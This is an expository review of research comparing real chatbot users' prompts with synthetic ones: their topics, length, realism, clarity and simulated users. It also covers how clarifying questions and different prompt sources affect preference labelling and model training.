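Estimates of WildChat's topic mix vary between analyses. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on the opening messages of 1,000 conversations and found that 61.9% asked for creative writing or similar assistance and 6.7% were about coding. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* puts programming at 14.5% and creative writing at 21.6% among WildChat's less active users. According to *Clio*, coding made up 15–25% of conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. These analyses use different samples, releases and categories, so a ten-point gap between two datasets means little unless the same researchers classified both.

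*Adopt ≠ Adapt* used GPT-4o-mini to sort conversations from WildChat and from Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, into the same categories. The Copilot data covers April to September 2024 and includes about 175,000 conversations sampled by day, as well as the full histories of 11,905 users. The table shows the percentage of conversations on some topics. Low-activity users were active on at most 10 days, and high-activity users on 26 or more.

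| Topic | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Shopping | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Even WildChat's occasional users asked for creative writing more than three times as often as Copilot's heaviest users did. But overall, WildChat's mix of topics was closer to that of Copilot's heavy users than to that of its light users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more, was 0.19 between WildChat and the heavy users and 0.28 between WildChat and the light users.

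The difference in the tasks people requested is even larger. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of Copilot conversations in the first ten days of the study to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. In WildChat, requests to generate text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% over a longer period.

A preference dataset can be just as far from everyday use. In InstructGPT's reward-model data, 45.6% of customers' prompts were requests to generate text, about four times the share in Copilot at the end of the study. The categories do not match exactly, and the two products are years apart. Still, like WildChat's visitors, InstructGPT's customers had gone out of their way to try a new model.

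Copilot's users are not a neutral standard either, because people who open a chatbot from a search engine will naturally ask it to look things up. *Clio* reports that Claude.ai's users differed significantly from those in both public datasets, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M stood out for prompts that tested the models' limits, including a large cluster requesting extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. These comparisons are good evidence that public logs over-represent certain uses, but they can't determine the correct shares $p_k$ for a training set, which depend on the product.

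Logs also go out of date. In the Copilot data, individual users changed their habits very little, and most of the overall change came from newcomers who behaved differently from the start. WildChat's 2023 conversations therefore reflect early adopters, and reweighting can't make these conversations represent the people who joined later. They also can't include questions about later events.

### Length and wording

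Real users' prompts can be longer than prompts written for training. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, WildChat's messages were the longest, with an average of 296 tokens, while the model-written prompts in Alpaca averaged 20. WildChat's average is a poor guide to a typical message, though. The standard deviation is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the mean, so some very long messages must be pulling the average up.

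*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found the opposite pattern in the Danish National Encyclopedia's search system, where a language model answers questions using articles that a search engine finds. The study compared 1,000 real queries from the system's logs with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from the encyclopedia's articles, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote that set twice, once as keywords and once as natural questions.

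| | Real queries | Written by GPT-5.2 | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

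A typical real query was *Menneskets anatomi* ("Human anatomy"). GPT-5.2 wrote queries three times as long, even though the researchers had given it real queries as examples of style. One was a request for a yes-or-no answer, with a brief justification, on whether impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European painting.

The counts of words and question marks are reliable. The figures for well-formed queries are less reliable because the categories overlap. GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to avoid full sentences in the keyword set, yet 38.1% of that set counted as well-formed.

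Rewriting queries as keywords brought their average length close to that of real queries, but one search method still improved results much more for the keyword set than for real queries. This method has a language model draft an imaginary answer and then looks for articles that resemble it. Compared with the best method that used no language model, it raised the share of queries for which the system found any article by 32.9 percentage points for the keyword set and 14.2 points for real queries.

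These are search queries, and people searching an encyclopedia have little reason to explain themselves. Hussain and Nielbo caution that queries to conversational systems may look quite different, and they make no claims about other languages. Real text is therefore not reliably long or short. Across both studies, its length varies widely, while each synthetic set keeps closer to a single pattern.

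Part of this variety comes from differences between people. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 139,535 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users, using a version of the data that separates what users ask for from how they word it. Within a handful of conversations, people settled into a few habitual phrasings, which they kept using for very different tasks. The researchers identified users by IP address, which Deshmukh and colleagues consider unreliable, so some "users" may be several people, and one person may be counted as several users.

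If Zhu and colleagues are right, collecting more prompts from the same people adds new topics faster than new ways of asking. That would be a reason to limit prompts per user, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It also suggests a weakness in Anthropic's early data, because a few labellers wrote most of it. Nobody has shown that labellers repeat the same ways of asking as much as WildChat's users do, but it seems likely.

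### Prompts that look real

In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked three people and three language models to rank prompts by how likely a real person would be to type them into a chatbot, which word counts can't show. Each annotator ranked 120 sets of three prompts: a real one from public chat logs, a templated one that inserted a topic into a fixed sentence, and one that Claude Opus 4.8 had written after seeing 20 real examples. All the prompts were about political issues or international conflicts. Ties were allowed, and a lower mean rank means that annotators judged the prompts more realistic.

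| | Real | Templated | Written by Claude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean rank from people | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| Mean rank from language models | 1.71 | 2.26 | 1.56 |

People rated Claude's prompts about as realistic as the real ones, while the language models rated them more realistic. The three people agreed little with one another, scoring 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), compared with 0.65 for the models. Their similar ratings for the two kinds of prompt could therefore mean that the prompts are equally realistic, or just that people are bad at telling them apart.

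The guidelines listed casual language, typos and missing details as signs of a real prompt, and textbook phrasing as a sign of an artificial one. They also included a warning that these cues can mislead, since professionals write polished requests and model-written prompts can contain deliberate typos. The warning also applies to prompt filters, because a developer who keeps only messy prompts to make the data realistic would drop the careful requests that some real users make.

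Chalkidis also found real prompts hard to use for systematic testing. The logs end before the recent conflict between Iran and the US and Israel began, so they contain only four prompts on it. On both immigration and AI, about four in five of the prompts that took a side took the same side. Generated prompts can fill such gaps, but they are only a model's prediction of what people would ask.

### Models that imitate users

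A user also has to react to answers and decide when to stop, which a single prompt doesn't test. Developers often have an assistant model play the user in simulated conversations. Naous and colleagues compared this approach with UserLM-8b, a model they trained to write the user's messages instead of the chatbot's. They used WildChat conversations for training and had GPT-4o summarize what each user wanted. A conversation with $K$ exchanges provides $K+1$ training examples, because the model also learns to end the conversation.

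The researchers measured several kinds of behavior, using conversations from another dataset, PRISM, as the standard for real users:

| | Real users | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0% | 74.4% | 94.6% |
| Word overlap with the summary of the user's aim | 1.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 90.2% | 3.3% | 80.2% |
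| Accuracy in ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | – | 1.4 | 63.5 |

GPT-4o, playing the user, had instructions to spread its request over several messages, keep them short and make an occasional typo. It still repeated its assigned aim too closely and almost never ended the conversation at the right moment. When the other model said it was unsure of an answer and asked for help, GPT-4o often stopped acting as the user and tried to answer the question itself. Larger assistant models were not consistently better at playing the user, presumably because developers train them to be the assistant.

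The detector's results seem to contradict the human rankings of Claude's prompts, perhaps because Claude was a newer model with real examples to work from, and because a trained detector can pick up patterns that people miss. Naous and colleagues also note that such detectors focus on assistant-style text, so UserLM-8b may score well partly because the detector was trained on little text like its output.

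The researchers also tested how much the simulated user affects an assistant's results. GPT-4o, as the assistant, solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers attribute the drop to more realistic users. Some of it may instead have occurred because UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the original task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain Python functions. The score is the same whether an assistant fails because the user was realistically vague or because the simulator left out something a real person would have mentioned.

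### Variety among users

Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that a large collection of real users' prompts is more varied than a synthetic one. They trained a copy of the same language model on the opening prompts of each dataset, then measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than any copy except those trained on the datasets themselves, and it came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. WildChat therefore seems to contain most of what the smaller datasets do.

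Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that real users from WildChat were less varied than the users in two of three recent synthetic datasets. They had a model list lasting facts about each user, such as "user is a Java developer", and calculated the average distance between users from numerical representations of these lists. A uniform sample of WildChat users scored 0.656, while the synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706. One reason is that many WildChat users talked only about coding, and many others had only a few conversations.

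After the researchers filtered WildChat and selected 5,000 users for diversity, the score rose to 0.737, higher than that of any synthetic set. A rise was to be expected given this selection, but it shows that developers can find varied users in WildChat if they select for them, whereas a random sample consists mainly of the most common kinds of user.

The study measures variety among users' traits, which need not match variety among their prompts. The lists of traits also contain errors, and more of them for real users. The share of facts that human annotators questioned or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. In one case, the model inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French, and in another it mistook the experience in a fictional cover letter for the user's own. Such errors could raise or lower the diversity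 score for reasons unrelated to the users.

### Clarity and intent

The evidence on clarity is much thinner. Zhao and colleagues observed that users' prompts are often not explicit and take more than one exchange to clarify, but they give examples, not counts. One user asked for a "ceer model paragraph" on why it is important to preserve "africa's national rainforest", without explaining what that was. Another typed "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which could be a question about price, repairs or paperwork. Users also switched languages within a message and changed subject halfway through a conversation.

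Chalkidis provides one of the few direct comparisons of real prompts with templated ones and Claude's. Two people read prompts and labelled what the writer wanted, such as help with writing, information or the model's opinion. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended label, they scored 0.82 for Claude's prompts, 0.60 for templated ones and 0.49 for real ones. Among the real prompts, they scored 0.97 on requests for help with writing, 0.40 on requests for information and 0.27 on requests for opinions.

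These scores probably overstate how unclear real prompts are. Claude wrote each of its prompts to express an intent it had been given, so the correct label was known in advance. For real prompts, a language model assigned the label afterwards and Chalkidis corrected it by hand. Nobody asked the users, who alone knew what they meant, so a mismatch may mean that his label was wrong. Requests for opinions are also hard to separate from requests for facts. He counted every question about what is ethical or what will happen as a request for an opinion, even though the person asking may have wanted facts.

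## Unclear requests rated without the user's context

Labellers who rate responses to other people's prompts have to guess what those people wanted, as Chalkidis's annotators did with strangers in a chat log. For example, a labeller rating a response to "make this better, its for my boss" has to guess what the boss is like. Anthropic's labellers avoided the problem by writing their own prompts, and OpenAI's skipped the most unclear ones.

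One labeller may imagine the boss as a stickler and pick the formal email, while another imagines a friend and picks the light correction. Their ratings look like a disagreement about quality, but they might agree completely if they knew who the boss was.

According to *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a request can be unclear because an expression lacks a part that readers expect, because a word or name has several possible referents, or because the answer depends on the perspective taken, even though the general meaning is clear. The title's question is probably unclear in two of these ways, since there are many championships and a club can be rich in revenue or in assets. In the email request, "better" has a clear general meaning, but the answer depends on whose standard is used.

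### How many requests are underspecified

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) had GPT-4o label 500 WildChat queries, and it marked more than 75% as underspecified. They had first limited the pool to non-toxic English queries that were sent to GPT-4 models, were between 15 and 100 characters long and ended in a question mark. This filter would have excluded the email request because it doesn't end in a question mark, and because it would be too long once the user pasted in the email. A hundred characters is roughly 25 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of an average WildChat message. The figure therefore describes short English questions rather than WildChat or chatbot traffic as a whole.

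The labels are also uncertain. The researchers checked samples of model-made labels against human annotations in their two main experiments, but did not check the labels for these queries. Their definition of an underspecified query is broad too. One of their examples is "Why do people lie?", and most people who ask that would be content with an answer.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, used narrower categories. GPT-4o sorted 3,580 queries from five test sets, including Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and could give a query more than one label:

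| Label | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---:|
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |

Three language models all labeled 1,881 of the queries, or 53%, as needing more context. So the share of unclear requests could be 2%, 18%, 53% or 76%, depending on what counts as unclear. Most of the requests in the 76% merely allow many good answers, but a developer who reads "76% underspecified" may conclude that an assistant should usually ask a question first.

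### The same two replies, rated at once and later

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) follows one unclear request through a whole conversation. A simulated user asks for a Python function that uses NLTK, a language-processing library, to tokenize a text file (split it into words). The request specifies the function's name and input, but not which tokenizer to use, how to handle errors or whether to clean up the text.

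One model responds with a complete function, based on a guess about what the user wants, and installation instructions. The function also converts the text to lower case, strips the punctuation and removes "stopwords", which are common words like "the". The other model responds with questions about the tokenizer, error handling and installation before writing any code.

When the researchers had a language model rate each reply's helpfulness, it gave the higher rating to the guess, which looked more complete. An automatic test of the code gave both replies zero, because the function in the guess was wrong and the clarifying question contained no function. When the score also included credit for efficiency and engagement, the question scored slightly higher.

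When the conversation continued, the simulated user objected to the additions in the first function. The model revised it, but the final version still failed because its output was missing stopwords. After the clarifying question, the user explained what they wanted, and the resulting code passed every test. When ratings were based on the next two or three turns, the clarifying question scored far higher than the function.

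A labeller can reasonably prefer the guess at first sight, since it is the only reply with code to assess. But the resulting preference pair marks the clarifying question as rejected, and training on that pair makes the policy less likely to ask next time.

To avoid this, Wu and colleagues score a reply by what tends to follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid x, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid x, y)} \left[ R^*(x, y, f \mid g) \right]$$

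Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation on task success and engagement, minus a penalty for length. The "multiturn-aware reward", MR, is the average of that score over simulated continuations. In training, the researchers sample a few turns ahead, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user.

### Labels assigned after the user has answered

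Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that ordinary labelling had taught models to guess, and built preference pairs from later turns instead. They used factual questions that people had typed into Google, for which several annotators had found answers. Each distinct answer stood for one simulated user who had that reading of the question in mind. The labelling went as follows:

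1. A model produces six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a second model writes the reply that each simulated user would give.
3. A third model uses each reply to answer the original question.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer scores the share who would have accepted it immediately.
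5. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score becomes the chosen response. A direct answer wins ties against a clarifying question.

One example is a query about "football", which GPT-4 and Gemini each answered as if it had only one meaning. Suppose one simulated user means American football and another means soccer. A correct answer about American football scores 1/2. Asking which sport the user means scores 2/2 if the model then answers both users correctly. If it answers only one correctly, the scores tie and the direct answer is preferred. The label therefore depends on both whether the query is ambiguous and whether the model can answer correctly after the user clarifies.

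For their main comparison, they trained models with DPO on pairs of clarifying questions. In one version, the preferences came from Starling, a public reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. In the other, they came from the simulated outcomes. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well a system's answers match the expected ones:

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
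|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels from later turns added about 4 to 6 points over single-turn labels. Some of that gain may come from the expected answers rather than the timing, because the outcome labels also used those answers and Starling did not have them.

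The results for clear questions are odder, because there was nothing to clarify. On questions with only one accepted answer, the Llama 2 system that always asked a clarifying question scored 38.3, while the one that answered directly scored 25.4. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. The simulated users may instead have given hints, since they knew which answer they were supposed to want. Although the researchers discarded replies that contained that answer, other replies could still have narrowed the possibilities. Real people who ask a factual question usually can't give such hints.

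The system that chose whether to ask lost much of the gain. With Llama 2, it asked about 56% of the time, and its choices matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, against 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. Learning when to ask seems harder than learning what to ask. The scoring gives each reading equal weight, so a reading that one person in a hundred intends counts as much as the usual one. This favours asking more than weighting readings by their frequency in real traffic would.

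### Giving the judge the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues kept the conversation to a single exchange but gave the judge more information about the user. They had language models write follow-up questions with possible answers, then picked one answer to each. For the query "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has hypertension. Queries had about nine such additions on average. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

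The researchers then compared three pairs of models, with three people judging each pair of responses. The table shows the average percentage of judges who agreed with the majority:

| Who saw the context | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 70.7 | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| Judges only | 75.0 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
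| Judges and responding models | 76.0 | 74.7 | 74.3 |

Agreement rose in every case, but among human judges only the increase from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. A two-to-one vote counts as 67% agreement, so the human judges probably still split on many examples even with context. For model judges, agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, and all of those increases were significant.

Context also changed which model won. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, and the rest were ties. When both the judges and the models had the context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%, and Gemma also overtook Jamba. When only the judges saw the context and the responses stayed the same, people preferred the same model as before in all three pairs. Context affected model judges' verdicts more. Giving it to the judge alone raised GPT-4o's share of wins from 39% to 54%, perhaps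 because the model judges were checking each response against the list of added details.

Judges given context also gave fewer reasons based on style, tone, length or formatting. The share fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, according to GPT-4o's sorting of their written explanations. The procedure may explain some of the drop among human judges, because those with context had to mark whether each response satisfied each added detail before giving an overall preference.

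This method makes ratings more consistent, but the ratings are for a user that a model invented. A developer who used them as preference data would have to store the context with the prompt. Otherwise, the policy would learn to answer everyone who asks about coffee as if they had hypertension. Developers can also fix an unclear prompt by rewriting it before a model responds.

### Early guesses are hard to undo

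Rating replies immediately would do little harm if users could easily correct a wrong guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into a series of messages. One maths problem began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages explained that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message, about melting, will give three hours instead of the correct five.

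In simulated conversations on six kinds of task, 15 models averaged about 65% when the instructions arrived in pieces and 90% when they arrived all at once. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations, and even for the strongest models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that splitting the instructions hadn't damaged them, the researchers also gave models all the pieces together as a list.

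Most of the drop came from unreliability. The models' best attempts were only a little worse than before, but their results varied much more between runs. They tended to fill in missing details, offer a full solution too early and keep relying on it after new information arrived, much as the stopwords mistake persisted after the user's correction. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may have changed since.

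### The case for guessing

Answering a clarifying question takes the user time and delays the response. If nearly everyone who sends a request wants the same thing, a good guess is more helpful than a question. Most open-ended requests have a reasonable default answer.

CollabLLM shows what happens when a model learns to ask more. Wu and colleagues tested it on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear:

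| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM asked a needless question in more than a quarter of the clear cases. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when a question is needed, CollabLLM does better than GPT-4o only when more than about 38% of questions are ambiguous. The share in real traffic is well above that threshold by the broad estimates above but far below it by the narrow ones, in which case answering without asking, as GPT-4o usually does, is the better policy.

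In a study where 201 people each wrote a document with an assistant's help, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Participants also tried the base model with an instruction to ask questions. Working with it took about 6% longer than without the instruction, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM drew a similar complaint. These complaints are about bad questions and don't show that people prefer a good guess to a good question.

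Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the opposite in *Is That Clear?*, at least for satisfaction. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a pair of earbuds. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. The second group was more satisfied and felt better understood. The researchers chose questions that could change the recommendation, so this is evidence only about useful questions.

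But two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke one of the stated requirements. People who had answered questions spent less time checking and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. When users give ratings based on later turns, they may therefore prefer a clarifying question because it makes them feel understood, even when the final answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues' tests of the finished code avoid this problem, but no such test exists for an email to a boss.

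Guesses about what a user wants also suit some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had a model rate GPT-4o's default responses for different kinds of user, and the responses seemed to fit Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged users best. This finding is tentative because human ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with the model's.

### When the later turns are simulated

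Few developers can have real people continue every conversation in a training set, so a language model usually plays the user. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o does this poorly, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem in customer-service conversations. Of GPT-4o's turns, 1% were short and 49% were polite, while 29% of real customers' turns were short and 15% were polite. A model trained with such simulated users may learn to ask questions that only a patient and articulate person would answer.

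Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Judge models had access to the user's goal when they scored each finished conversation, while the assistant had only the messages. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a model role-playing the user won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained version, no measurable gain. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages won 58%.

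On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, with no significant difference in maths and coding. Increasing model size helped the fine-tuned simulator but not the role-playing model. WildBench also comes from WildChat, which may favour the fine-tuned simulator, but the study with people doesn't have that problem.

These results are hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which trained with a role-playing simulator and still did better with real people. The kind of task doesn't explain the difference, since CollabLLM's participants wrote documents, a task close to those on which Suh and colleagues found role-playing simulators weakest. The two projects also used different models, rewards and baselines, and nobody has yet tested which of these matters.

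Researchers are trying to improve the simulators. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that giving a simulator a profile of the user's knowledge and writing style raised the correlation between its results and human judgements by 26%. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to write the user's next message and to rate each of the assistant's turns from the user's point of view.

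Some products now ask clarifying questions before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's deep research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, as an example. But research agents still rarely ask on their own. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave several agents underspecified queries without telling them that anything was missing. Every agent's most common response was to answer without mentioning the gap, even though the answers to many of these queries got worse. When an agent recognized the gap, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. GPT-5.4 with tools was among the agents that did this more often. Stating an assumption gives a labeller an answer to rate and shows the user what to correct, but Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that the model may not fully abandon the assumption after the user corrects it.

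## Training the same model on prompts from different sources

Real users' prompts differ from synthetic ones in topic, length and probably clarity, but training on either kind might still produce similar models. Testing this requires changing the prompts while keeping the rest of the training the same, which comparisons of ready-made preference datasets don't do. For example, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five DPO datasets by training the same Llama and Qwen models on each. Training on a dataset of coding preferences mainly improved scores on coding tests, and led to lower scores on maths, reasoning and instruction following than training on UltraFeedback or two other datasets. This fits the idea that a model improves most on the kinds of prompt it trained on. But the datasets also contained different responses and labels, so the comparison can't show how much the prompts contributed.

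### LMSYS prompts and synthetic prompts

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, came much closer to isolating the prompts. Their paper, from NVIDIA, is mainly about training algorithms, and they compared prompt sources to try out their testing method. They first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate 100,000 responses that a larger NVIDIA model had written to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They then used this starting model to build two preference datasets:

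1. They took 120,000 other LMSYS prompts for one dataset and synthetic prompts for the other.
2. The starting model produced several responses to each prompt.
3. Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large reward model, scored the responses.
4. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random response became the rejected one.
5. They trained a copy of the starting model on each dataset with DPO.

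Language models wrote the synthetic prompts, in a process similar to the one used for UltraChat. Sun and colleagues do not give the size of the synthetic set, so one dataset may have been larger than the other. The comparison is otherwise well controlled, because the same model wrote all the responses, the same reward model rated them, and each response was sampled, rated and stored with the same version of its prompt.

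The reward model, Nemotron, also judged the main tests. Sun and colleagues treat its scores as the ground truth, in place of judgments from the labellers a developer would want to satisfy. Training and testing therefore reward the same qualities, but the results show only how highly Nemotron scored each model, and people might disagree with those scores.

In the table, the win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the trained model beat the starting model. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over three training runs.

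| Test prompts | Measure | Trained on LMSYS prompts | Trained on synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1,024 held-out LMSYS prompts | Win rate | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.0 |
| | Average score | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.487 ± 0.008 |
| 805 AlpacaEval prompts | Win rate | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 73.3 ± 1.1 |
| | Average score | 5.600 ± 0.006 | 5.635 ± 0.015 |

LMSYS prompts worked better on the LMSYS test, and synthetic prompts worked better on AlpacaEval. Sun and colleagues emphasize the first result, which they say matches their intuition, but the second is about as well supported. On the LMSYS test, the intervals overlap only for the average scores, and on AlpacaEval they overlap only for the win rates.

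They also ran MT-Bench, with Mistral Large 2 as the grader. The scores fluctuated so much during training that one can conclude hardly anything from them about either set of prompts.

AlpacaEval is therefore the only usable evidence on whether the advantage of LMSYS prompts holds on other tests, and the advantage disappeared there. The explanation depends on how closely AlpacaEval resembles the synthetic prompts, which the researchers did not measure. If the two are similar, each model simply did best on the test most like its training data; if they are not, training on the synthetic prompts generalized better to unfamiliar requests.

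The starting model had already trained on 100,000 LMSYS prompts, which could have affected the comparison, because it may have learned less from 120,000 more than it would have from prompts of a new kind. Sun and colleagues also used LMSYS prompts to decide which settings and which saved version of each model to keep. Selecting on AlpacaEval-like prompts might have given different results on AlpacaEval. The two sets of prompts may also have differed in difficulty. According to *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), difficult prompts, on which a model's own responses get low average scores, contribute little to DPO.

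The choice of prompt source affected scores much less than training itself did. The starting model averaged 5.284 on the LMSYS test. Training on LMSYS prompts raised that by 0.219, and training on synthetic prompts raised it by 0.203, or 93% as much. On AlpacaEval, training on LMSYS prompts produced 86% of the gain from training on synthetic ones.

Other choices mattered more than the source of the prompts. With one of the paper's own algorithms, generating new responses throughout training instead of using a fixed set raised the LMSYS win rate from 70.2% to 78.6%, a gain of more than twice the difference between the two prompt sources.

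### More data from Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a much larger effect. It examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous models. Companies with more models on the site receive more of its visitors' prompts, and the researchers asked whether training on those prompts would help a company's models rank higher.

The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from the company Cohere, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Arena conversations. The rest came from a private collection of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding data. Each run lasted about 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or roughly 166,000 examples. The training was supervised, so it used no preference pairs.

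The researchers tested the models on the 500 English prompts of Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o to choose between each model's response and one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, as an unrelated test.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
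| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The reported relative gain of 112%, from 23.5% to 49.9%, is so large partly because the first model was weak. With 70% Arena data, the model only matched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 30% added 19 points, while raising it from 30% to 70% added just 7, so a developer could get much of the benefit and still use other data for most of the training mixture.

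The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the Arena examples came with their own responses. The model could have learned a style of answering that GPT-4o favours, whatever the prompt. Arena examples also replaced maths, code and multilingual data, so the three models also differed in the other data they were trained on.

Some of the gain could also come from repeated prompts. The researchers removed duplicates from 197,217 single-exchange Arena conversations, which cut the data by about a fifth. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. A developer with one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the next month's. The training mixture might have contained some Arena-Hard prompts for the same reason. But if 9% of the Arena-Hard prompts were repeats and the model won every one, that would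 add at most about 7 points to the win rate, and the other 19 or so would need another explanation.

### Fitting the site or learning what people want

LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, disputed the result. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that Arena-Hard can't support a claim about gains in Chatbot Arena, because it is a fixed set of 500 items graded by a language model, with no human votes.

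The objection is right about what the experiment measured. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its results correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's human rankings. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained specifically on Arena data will gain as much with human voters as with GPT-4o. The researchers could have checked this by entering the three models in the Arena. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives the 112% figure and attributes it to Arena-Hard, not to the live site.

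The two sides also disagree about whether such gains are a problem. The researchers see a risk of overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and performs worse elsewhere. According to *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025), a blog post about the dispute, the organizers think access to the data is good because it helps companies optimize for the preferences of millions of people.

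The MMLU scores suggest that Arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable, but they don't show whether its answers to open-ended requests from people outside Arena got better. The researchers take the lack of improvement on MMLU as a sign that the gains don't generalize, but there is little reason to expect practice at answering chat requests to help a model answer multiple-choice questions about law or chemistry. The scores also don't follow the share of Arena data, since they fell by 2.1 points and then mostly recovered.

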